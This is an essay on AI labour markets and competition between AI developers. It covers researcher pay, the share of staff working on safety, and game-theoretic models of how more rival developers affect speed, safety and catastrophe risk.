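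Reports from China disagree about the highest pay for AI talent. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts it at 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which draws on interviews with recruiters and staff, puts it above 100 million yuan, but only for a few people at each company. It reports that ordinary researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan, and one of them said the minimum pay such a researcher would accept had doubled in a year. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports salaries of up to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options.

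A job listing is firmer evidence, because the employer chose the figure. According to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job listed at $555,000, but the listing doesn't show what that person earned. Together, the reports make it fairly certain that pay is very high and rising, but they aren't precise enough to establish the $3 million figure used in the test.

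### A bidding war between equals

宁 argued that companies bid for a researcher according to what they would lose if a rival employed that person. A hypothetical example shows how far this can push pay above output. Two equal developers, A and B, want the same researcher. Wherever she works, she creates $1 million a year of new value, which her employer keeps, and shifts $4 million of profit from the other developer to her employer. She starts at A on a salary of $2 million.

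If B hires her, it gains $5 million and stops losing $4 million, so it would pay up to $9 million. A would pay just as much to keep her. The table is in millions of dollars a year.

| Where she works | Her salary | Effect on A's profit | Effect on B's profit | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the bidding | 2 | +3 | −4 | +1 |
| B, after the bidding | 9 | −4 | −4 | +1 |

Her salary has risen by $7 million and her output hasn't changed. Both developers would be better off if she had chosen another career, yet each would rather pay her salary than let the other hire her.

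The raise, like an estate agent's higher commission, is not itself wasteful, but recruiting does use up resources. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), relaying a Business Insider article, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, holds daily meetings about how to win over a single candidate. It bought one candidate, a classically trained violinist, an unusual stringed instrument. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took soup to an OpenAI employee he wanted to hire, and OpenAI later began taking soup to candidates too. This is a good example of Frank and Cook's mutually offsetting investments, though the cost is trivial next to the salaries.

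The loss is larger if the $9 million attracts a second researcher from a job where their work was worth $3 million to society. If that person also creates $1 million of new value at a developer, society is $2 million worse off.

### What a researcher carries to a new employer

The total in the table rises if moving makes the research more productive. Suppose the researcher knows that A has already tried some of B's planned experiments without success, and this saves B $5 million of computing. The total for that year rises from $1 million to $6 million. Alternatively, she might create $2 million at B instead of $1 million because B has more chips for her to use or a team that suits her better.

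These gains could be large in AI. A model's recipe is the set of choices behind it, such as its size and mix of training data, and everyone's models improve as recipes spread. 智能涌现 reports that one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, and that hiring the right person can quickly close the gap with a competitor. When Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, his experience reportedly helped produce the advances behind ByteDance's Seedance model.

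Some of what B gains this way is still A's loss, since catching up takes customers from the leader. The saving to society is the work that B no longer has to repeat. Employers care more about their own losses than about this saving. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses that keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Society loses the work of a researcher who sits idle for that time, and it also loses when useful knowledge spreads more slowly.

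### Where the people come from

A developer that hires from another developer draws nobody away from the rest of society, and a good deal of AI hiring is of this kind. Using figures from People in AI, 宁 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, which left it with seven fewer. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, so it clearly did add people. (Its researchers' median stay of 0.8 years sounds like constant turnover, but if that growth took a year, 60 percent of the staff would be new even if nobody had left.)

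Some AI staff in China are moving away from frontier development. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff in a year. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, the ByteDance team that trains its main models, and almost 30 of them joined a single competitor. Others from ByteDance founded companies, but most of these avoided the crowded market for general-purpose models. One makes software agents that work across several apps. A recruiter told Tech星球 that fewer teams now insist on building their own base models, which is what one would hope to see if too many had been trying. Researchers who do found another frontier developer matter more than their number suggests, because each new developer also competes for staff.

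*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. The top tenth of firms by AI hiring made 55.8 percent of AI hires in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. Hiring for other jobs was more concentrated, with the top tenth making around 83 percent of hires. The leading firms also changed more often in AI. In the United States, 72.6 percent of the firms most central to AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent for other work.

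Li and colleagues found that firms were worth about 2.3 percent more the year after a typical-sized improvement in their position in this network. But a firm's value rises whether its new staff create something or take business from a rival, so this finding doesn't help with the test. The data also stop in 2022 and include AI workers at firms such as Walmart and General Motors, which don't train frontier models.

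The worry about talent applies better to researchers who leave universities, because a university's discoveries often benefit people who never pay for them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the migration of AI researchers to companies as well documented, and notes that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. That share probably reflects access to chips as much as where researchers work. A researcher who can't afford to train a large model at a university may achieve far more at a company, and the $600,000 in the test could be much too high for that person. The loss is more likely to come from teaching, and from research that needs little computing and that no company would fund.

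### How many work on safety

Some of the people developers hire try to make AI safer, which could benefit everyone. Olson (2026) roughly estimated their number in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, they made up about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

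The 11,000 include many people who do no research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs grew within a year from 17 to 31 percent of open positions at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If half of the 11,000 worked on research and engineering, safety's share of that half would be 6.8 percent. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of the staff may be higher than its share of computing, since training experiments tend to need a lot of computing per person.

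Publications are a worse guide. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to sort the titles of 378 publications from three developers and found that the share of Anthropic's publications that were about safety had fallen. But readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety articles on a separate website, and that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

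If safety staff are 3.4 percent of those hired, there are about 28 other hires for each of them. If each of those others left society $1 million worse off, a safety researcher would have to do $28 million of good to offset the harm. That is plausible if the work prevents a disaster, but anyone relying on this argument would still need to explain why the researcher couldn't do the same work outside a developer. Hiring safety staff from a rival, as OpenAI did, doesn't increase the number of safety researchers. It helps only if they can do more good at the new employer, in which case the most useful move might be to xAI.

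### The case that AI draws too few

High pay also draws new people into the field. A student who chooses AI over physics is still a loss to physics, so the gain to society depends on what recruits would otherwise have done. Murphy and colleagues cited securities trading as work in which most of the income comes from other traders. If AI mainly recruits people who would have gone into trading, society could gain even if most of their AI salary reflects profit taken from rival developers.

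The spread of recipes strengthens this case, because the employer that pays for research doesn't capture its full value. In the $3 million example, suppose 90 percent of the salary reflects profit taken from rivals, leaving $300,000 of new value. The move would still benefit society if other companies and users gained more than $300,000 from the researcher's ideas. Many good researchers probably provide that much value to others, unless their work also makes a catastrophe more likely.

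### What would settle it

Career records would show how many of the developers' new staff came from outside the industry, and from which jobs. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, offers a way to count people who develop AI separately from the many others with AI-related jobs. Researchers would need to combine such a count with job histories after 2022, including university jobs, and with data on actual pay instead of reported offers. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as safety work.

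Measuring how much of a salary reflects profit taken from rivals is harder. Noncompete clauses could help because they put up to a year between a researcher's departure and their arrival at a rival. An economist with both companies' records could measure what the old team lost when the researcher left and what the new team gained when the researcher arrived. If the new team's gain were mostly sales taken from the old one, the salary would overstate the researcher's value to society.

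Any answer may soon be out of date, because AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic said that its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An outside assessment by the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP 2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic gave its researchers.

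Tadepalli used a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Suppose AI quadruples the amount of research labor while computing stays the same. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. What happens to the value of one more human depends on how AI provides that labor:

- If AI systems do the same work as people, one more person adds only about 54 percent as much as before, because there is already plenty of labor for the available chips.
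- If AI instead makes each person four times as productive but can't work without them, one more person adds about 2.1 times as much as before.

In the first case, developers should eventually stop paying so much for people, and the drain on other fields would shrink. In the second, they would have reason to bid even more. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a developer could vary the number of people on similar projects while holding their computing and AI tools fixed.

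Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much research is done by AI and how they allocate their computing power. Those figures would help, but they wouldn't show what one more person adds. Outsiders may also struggle to get the details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

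## Ask whether each developer cuts safety as rivals join

A developer can use the same researchers and chips to finish its next model sooner or to test it more carefully. Another rival can raise or lower what the developer gains by finishing sooner. In the Tullock contest, each contestant tries less hard once there are more than two, but effort there costs only money, whereas a developer's haste can also cause a disaster that hurts its rivals.

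### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) gives the simplest model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

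A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting safety. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 4, giving up all of its safety closes only a quarter of the gap between them.

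Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of knowledge. In the first, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains 0.01 × es/µ. But its safety level matters only if it wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams, so it also loses 0.01/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and if that is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Additional rivals leave the gain unchanged but reduce the loss, because each team is less likely to win and so its safety level is less likely to matter.

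If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a team needs a capability of at least 1.5 to choose complete safety when there are two teams, and at least 3 when there are five.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up must choose s − Δ to draw level. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to compete. With an enmity of 0.5, a margin of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 percent chance of disaster, while a margin of 0.5 or more gives complete safety. The margin averages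 µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join.

The table uses their formulas to compare the chance of disaster, in percent, with two teams and with five at an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | Nobody's capability known: 2 teams | 5 teams | Only own capability known: 2 teams | 5 teams | Everyone's capability known: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 56 | 72 | 42 | 67 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 19 | 44 | 23 | 45 |
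| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 12 | 27 |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but there are two exceptions when µ is 4. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, teams take no risks until there are more than eight of them. If teams know only their own capability, five are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explained that only weak teams take risks here, and that the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. The winner is more likely to have cut some safety with five teams than with two (24 percent compared with 14 percent), but it cuts much less on average. This exception isn't very reassuring, since at this level of enmity it appears only once the risk has fallen to about 5 percent.

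Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. When µ is 1, everyone's capability is public, and enmity is at its maximum, five teams have an 83 percent chance of disaster. Either removing three teams or keeping all five and halving enmity reduces that to 67 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed that enmity falls by half if every team promises to give away half of the prize and values the chosen causes as highly as its own profits.

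### Is it dangerous to know how rivals are doing?

In the table, teams are always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' capability can lower or raise the risk. With two teams, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent when µ is 1, but raises it from 4.7 to 12 percent when µ is 4.

These results depend on the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It calls a race more decisive if a small lead gives a larger chance of winning, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Under a standard formula for such contests, a team that leads its only rival by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5 and 88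 percent if it is 20.

Contestants who learn that they are close to their rivals may then cut safety to get ahead, while those who learn that they are far apart have less reason to compete. An earlier version of the analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that public information about capability is more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. Publishing everyone's capability makes the race safer as luck becomes more important.

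Luck also changes how much an additional rival affects safety. Suppose the developers are equally capable and know it. Under the strict rule, they abandon all precautions even if there are only two. Under the formula that allows for luck, each of n developers chooses a safety level of n/(em(n − 1)), where e is enmity and m is decisiveness. If m is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20 percent with two developers, 40 percent with three, 50 percent with five and 56 percent with ten. The third developer adds 20 percentage points and the tenth adds less than 1. If luck is occasionally enormous, as in some of Ryvkin and Drugov's contests, a little haste would rarely change who wins when there are many developers, and more rivals might not reduce safety at all.

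### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off when one of them builds AGI.

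An invented example with the same features can show why. Equal firms share a fixed total of resources. If they spent all of it on speed, AGI would arrive after two years on average, and if they spent half, it would take four. Each firm's chance of being first is its share of the industry's spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its own resources that the winner spent on speed. A safe AGI brings the winner 100, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whether or not it won. The interest rate is 5 percent a year.

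| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average wait in years | Expected payoff to each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm had twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 13.8 | +71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 9.0 | +17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 8.0 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 7.3 | −13 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 6.9 | −22 | 29.9% |

A lone firm gains from speed only by getting its own prize sooner. With two firms, there is an even chance that the firm that succeeds first has taken the prize from its rival, rather than just won sooner what it would have won anyway. With ten firms, that chance is nine in ten. Speed is therefore worth more to each firm as the number of firms grows. The danger doesn't make a firm want to lose, since a rival's AGI would be just as dangerous as its own.

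The critical number in the example is three. With five firms, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 14.5 after allowing for catastrophe, but faces an expected loss of 27.3 whoever wins. All five would prefer that nobody ever built AGI. But a firm that stopped while the others carried on would give up its chance of the prize and still face most of the danger. After allowing for interest, it can expect to lose 9.4 by racing and 18.8 by stopping. Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), saying that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

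In this example, the critical number is always 2 plus the prize divided by the loss. It would be 12 if the prize were ten times the loss, and it falls toward 2 as the loss grows. A worse catastrophe makes firms more careful but doesn't stop them from racing. If the loss were 900 instead of 100, each of five firms would put only 5.6 percent of its resources into speed, yet would be 31 worse off on average when AGI arrived. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It also finds that even the threat of an existential catastrophe doesn't necessarily restrain them.

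More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect on safety reverses at the critical number. Below it, firms want AGI to arrive sooner. Extra resources shorten the wait, which lets firms put a larger share into safety. Above the critical number, firms would like to delay AGI, so they have a reason to hold back on speed. But if everyone has more resources, AGI will come soon anyway and holding back achieves less, so firms put a larger share into speed. In the example, these changes are under one percentage point, except for the lone firm. It would be hard to justify giving developers more or less computing power based on effects that small.

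The assumption of a fixed pool matters because a new developer may bring new money. If every firm instead brings as much as each of the two firms had in the table, the chance of catastrophe with five firms is 28.0 percent, hardly different from before, but AGI arrives after 2.9 years instead of 7.3. That leaves people outside the firms much less time to prepare.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances, and so can adding a cautious public developer. Merging the five firms in the example into two would lower the chance of catastrophe from 27 to 22 percent. A public developer that puts safety first might win the race itself, and its rivals have less reason to hurry if losing to it would be fairly safe. For the same reason, a private firm that credibly commits to going slowly can persuade others to slow down. So a developer's effect on the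 race depends partly on how careful it is.

### Two firms that watch each other

Real developers adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and there is no finish line. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both firms' profits.

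The firms can race, or they can keep to the threshold and take no risk. To see what decides between these, suppose that developing at full speed makes a firm's profit grow by 10 percent a year, and that a rival at full speed reduces it by 6 percent a year. Safety keeps up with half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year, and if both keep to the threshold, by 2 percent. Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, the firms then behave as follows:

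- If the hazard is below 2 percent a year, they race. The extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs, so no agreement to hold back would last.
- If it is between 2 and 5 percent, either outcome is possible. Both firms would do better by holding back together, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.
- If it is above 5 percent, perpetual racing can't last. A firm with a lead would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never did, because safety is worth more to it than the 5 points of growth it gives up.

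These cutoffs reflect only the firms' profits. At a hazard of 1.9 percent a year, the firms would race, and the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be about 32 percent. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

Faster safety research helps in this model. If safety could keep up with development at 80 percent of full speed, holding back would sacrifice less growth, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent. Starting far above the threshold makes things worse because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. A leader facing a long wait for safety to catch up may race forever even when the hazard is high.

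Seeing a rival's progress sooner can help firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is almost the opposite of the effect Armstrong and colleagues emphasized. The model supposes that each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. The delay doesn't matter if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where restraint fails anyway, or above the upper one, where restraint can last whatever the delay. Between the cutoffs, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. With interest at 5 percent in the example, the longest delay that allows restraint is about 13 months for a hazard of 2.1 percent a year and over five and a half years for 2.5 percent.

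Both results make sense. In a race where each firm chooses only once, learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety a firm gives up. If firms can respond to each other, they can use that knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up, and the threat of punishment may keep everyone slow. Developers release models every few months and can change their plans in between, so the case for openness seems stronger, at least while no single release decides the contest.

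Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't show what happens when a third enters. A third firm could make a joint slowdown more or less likely. If its racing took another 6 percent a year off each rival's profit, the profits of three firms racing together would shrink by 2 percent a year. They would then gain from slowing down together even if there were no danger. But there would also be one more firm to watch, and any of the three could spoil the arrangement by racing.

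### Which assumptions make additional rivals dangerous?

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each contestant chooses | A safety level | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Its speed at every moment |
| What coming first brings | A single prize | A single prize | Higher profits for as long as the lead lasts |
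| Who loses in a disaster | Every team | Every firm, whether or not it raced | Both firms |
| What another rival does | Usually raises the risk | Raises the risk when resources are fixed | Not studied, since there are always two firms |

In the models where contestants compete for one prize and can't respond to each other's choices, more rivals lead to less safety. A contestant that rushes takes most of its extra chance of winning from the others, while the danger falls on everyone.

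Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can cause a race to the bottom when deploying first gives an advantage. It can also cause the opposite problem, too little entry, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experience. They also found that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. This is worrying for AI because developers copy one another's methods within months.

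Several frontier AI developers have succeeded commercially so far, and leads have been short-lived, so a developer doesn't lose everything when a rival gets ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity is below its maximum, and additional rivals should do less harm than in a contest for a single prize. They would do much more harm if developers came to believe that the next lead would be permanent, for example because AI was about to take over AI research. Developers might then cut safety before anyone knew whether the belief was true.

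The models with a single prize also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer in fifth place can still build something dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that a race becomes more dangerous as safety depends more on the losers, because each contestant is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

The effect of one more rival also depends on how many there are already. If nobody knows anyone's capability in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the safety level keeps falling in proportion to 1/n. But in the example with fixed resources, going from one firm to three raises the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points, while going from five to ten raises it by 1.8. The example with equally capable developers has a similar pattern. If frontier AI has about ten developers, removing one would make the others safer by less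 than one percentage point in either example. Gan calculates the size of the effect in a model fitted to a period of rapid AI progress.

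## Calculate catastrophe risk as the number of developers changes

Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, regardless of what its rivals do. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three developers causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. With eight developers, it is 14.9 percent. But developers might all fail for the same reason, such as a hidden flaw in a safety method they all use. If that is the only source of risk, the total stays at 2 percent however many developers there are. If a shared flaw accounts for half of each developer's 2 percent and the rest is independent, the total is 4.0 percent with three developers and 8.7 percent with eight.

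Shared flaws raise the risk of disaster when safety methods are meant to back each other up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety methods that each fail 10 percent of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10 percent if they always coincide. With developers, overlapping failures lower the total risk for a given risk per developer, because one developer's failure is enough to cause disaster. A flaw in every developer's safety methods makes each developer more dangerous, but it also means that each additional developer adds less risk.

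There is some evidence that AI models fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studied 38 models and adjusted for the fact that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Pairs of models scored about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. A catastrophe may depend more on a company's security and testing than on what exam questions measure, but these results make it hard to believe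 that developers' failures are completely unrelated.

If developers' failures are unrelated, the tenth developer adds 1.7 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe, almost as much as the second. This is more than the effect of making rivals hurry, which was under one point in both earlier racing examples. A careless newcomer adds much more. One developer with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is slightly more dangerous than five with a 2 percent chance each.

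### The most optimistic developer decides

Each developer has to judge whether a new model is safe enough to train or release. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyzed projects that any one of several people can start alone. Each person wants to act only if the project would do good overall, but estimates its value with an independent random error. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly believing that the project is good. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, or 29 percent for two people, 50 percent for four and 75 percent for eight.

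Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, but the project goes ahead if the most optimistic person favors it. The highest estimate in a large group tends to be further from the truth than the highest in a small group.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people should be more cautious when more of them could act. In one of their examples, four people do best if each goes ahead only when their estimate of a project's value is above 1, instead of above 0. This would reduce the chance that they carry out a harmful project from 50 to 9 percent, and they would still carry out a project with a true value of +1 about 94 percent of the time. Voting also reduces the risk. Five people acting separately would carry out the harmful project 58 percent of the time, but a majority of them would favor it only 3 percent of the time.

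The same problem can prevent a useful agreement. If a pause in AI development needs every developer's consent, one developer that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can block it. A mistaken veto becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history gives their principle uncertain support, since mavericks who ignored others' judgment produced much of past progress. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But other people could correct most of those mavericks' mistakes, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe. A better reason to doubt the 50 percent figure is that developers see much of the same evidence, so their errors will partly coincide. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the profit developers make by going ahead.

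### What a month of delay is worth

So far each developer's danger has been a fixed number, but it also depends on how fast the developer works. Gan models a period that begins when AI can automate the programming in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the developer chooses a fixed share for capability research. A developer that devotes 50 percent to capability research gets through the period in 18 months.

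A powerful model adds risk every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks. In Gan's baseline, a year of research cuts the danger of every later model to 36 percent of what it would have been. Delaying the next model therefore gives developers time to learn how to make it safer, but it also exposes everyone to the existing models for longer.

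Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. When three developers race at full speed, V is 8.3 percent a month, so one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

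Equal developers that race settle at the speed where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the interest rate, 0.25 percent a month.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain. The rest goes to them equally, whoever wins.

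To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are three developers. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 1 and the winner gets another 3, so each has an expected payoff of 2 and π is 0.5. Finishing a month sooner raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. That is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. Getting the payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. The developer weighs this gain against only the danger from its own work, which is a third of V, so it will accept a month's delay only if V is at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent.

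Under a common rule, all three developers finish together, so delay doesn't reduce anyone's chance of the prize, and it lowers the danger at all three. The industry as a whole gains from another month of delay whenever V is above 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower.

### Two, three or four developers

When Gan changes the number of developers, each keeps the same amount of computing power. The prize stays at three times what each developer gets anyway, so π falls from 0.60 with two developers to 0.43 with four. The number of rivals rises faster than π falls, so the hurdle rises.

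| | Nr, percent a month | κ(N − 1)π, percent a month | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four racing | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

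A fifth developer would make no difference, because with four, each already spends 95 percent of its computing power on capability and the other 5 percent on safety. This is unrealistic, since it leaves no computing power to serve customers. Gan omits customer revenue from the developers' payoffs, so they lose nothing by giving it up. A real company would probably spend well under 95 percent on capability, so the figure for four developers is less reliable than the figure for two.

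The formula also applies to a single developer. It would have no rival to beat and would take all of the danger into account, so it would choose the same speed as under the common rule. Going from three developers to two reduces catastrophe risk much less than going from two to one.

Reducing the advantage of a head start can lower the risk as much as removing a competitor. If a head start helped half as much (κ = 0.0375), three developers would spend 8 percent of their computing on capability and the risk would be 49 percent, slightly lower than with two developers at the original κ.

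Gan also tested how much of the extra danger comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If developers still competed but each counted all the danger from its own work, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Removing either cause alone would prevent most of the risk. The two causes reinforce each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much reward to take the same risk.

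### Where the 75 percent comes from

The 75 percent is an input to the model, so the calculation is not evidence that the risk is that high. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a group of forecasters. They offered the figure "for the sake of example", along with the 18 months and the three companies. The group also supplied the 40 percent risk under strict safety rules, which Gan used to work out how much safety research helps.

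The speed of the race is an assumption too. Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend exactly 50 percent on capability. The results for two and four developers depend on this choice.

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the probability one group of forecasters gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. The value of a month for three racing developers is only 1.7 percent, which is still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. A fourth developer would still make the others race harder, but under Gan's formula it could raise the risk only from 25 to about 30 percent.

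To keep the developers at 50 percent in this milder case, Gan had to weaken the contest so much that a one-year lead improves a developer's odds against a rival by only about 12 percent, compared with 150 percent in the main case. Twelve percent seems low for an industry in which customers switch to the best model within months. So either the danger is greater than in the milder case, or something Gan leaves out, such as revenue from customers, is holding developers back.

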